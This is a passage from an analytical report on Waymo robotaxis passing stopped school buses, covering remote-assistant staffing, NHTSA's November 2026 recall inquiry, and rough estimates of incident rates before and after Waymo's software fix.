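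We also can't estimate from one wrong answer how often remote assistants are wrong. Their correct answers don't lead to federal investigations, and nobody outside the companies knows how many questions the assistants answer. Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that the companies had refused to disclose how often people intervene.

Waymo's staffing sets only a loose upper limit on how often its cars can ask for help. The company writes in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives more than four million miles a week. That is at most about 11 seconds of an assistant's time per mile, enough for a ten-second question about once a mile.

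### The recall query of November 2026

NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the recall had worked and what caused the incidents that happened after the fix. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The inquiry was still open in late November 2026.

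Most of the incidents could happen after the fix even if it greatly reduced the risk. Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September 2025, when the faulty software was in wide use, and the end of the fix's installation. At four million miles a week, they would have driven about 200 million in the following year. If the rate of incidents per mile had fallen by 80%, there would still have been about twice as many incidents in that year as in the earlier period. School holidays make this estimate too high, and NHTSA hasn't published the counts needed for a proper comparison.

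Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without receiving a citation. Waymo found the first incident it linked to the defect through its own monitoring, and that incident led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when cars meet few school buses.

Even a perfect fix would have removed only the violations caused by the rule for making way. It would not have stopped an assistant from giving a wrong answer, or helped a car that failed to recognise the signals. An engineer who fixes an exception therefore needs to know how many violations each cause produces. If the rule caused 60% of them, a perfect fix would still leave 40%.

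Waymo blames the violations on the interaction between a feature for making way and a new prediction method, and it doesn't mention contradictory training examples. Such examples do exist on the road. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and a policy that copied most of the traffic that morning would have learned to pass it too. But none of this establishes that conflicting training data caused the violations, and neither Waymo nor the investigators have reported that it did.
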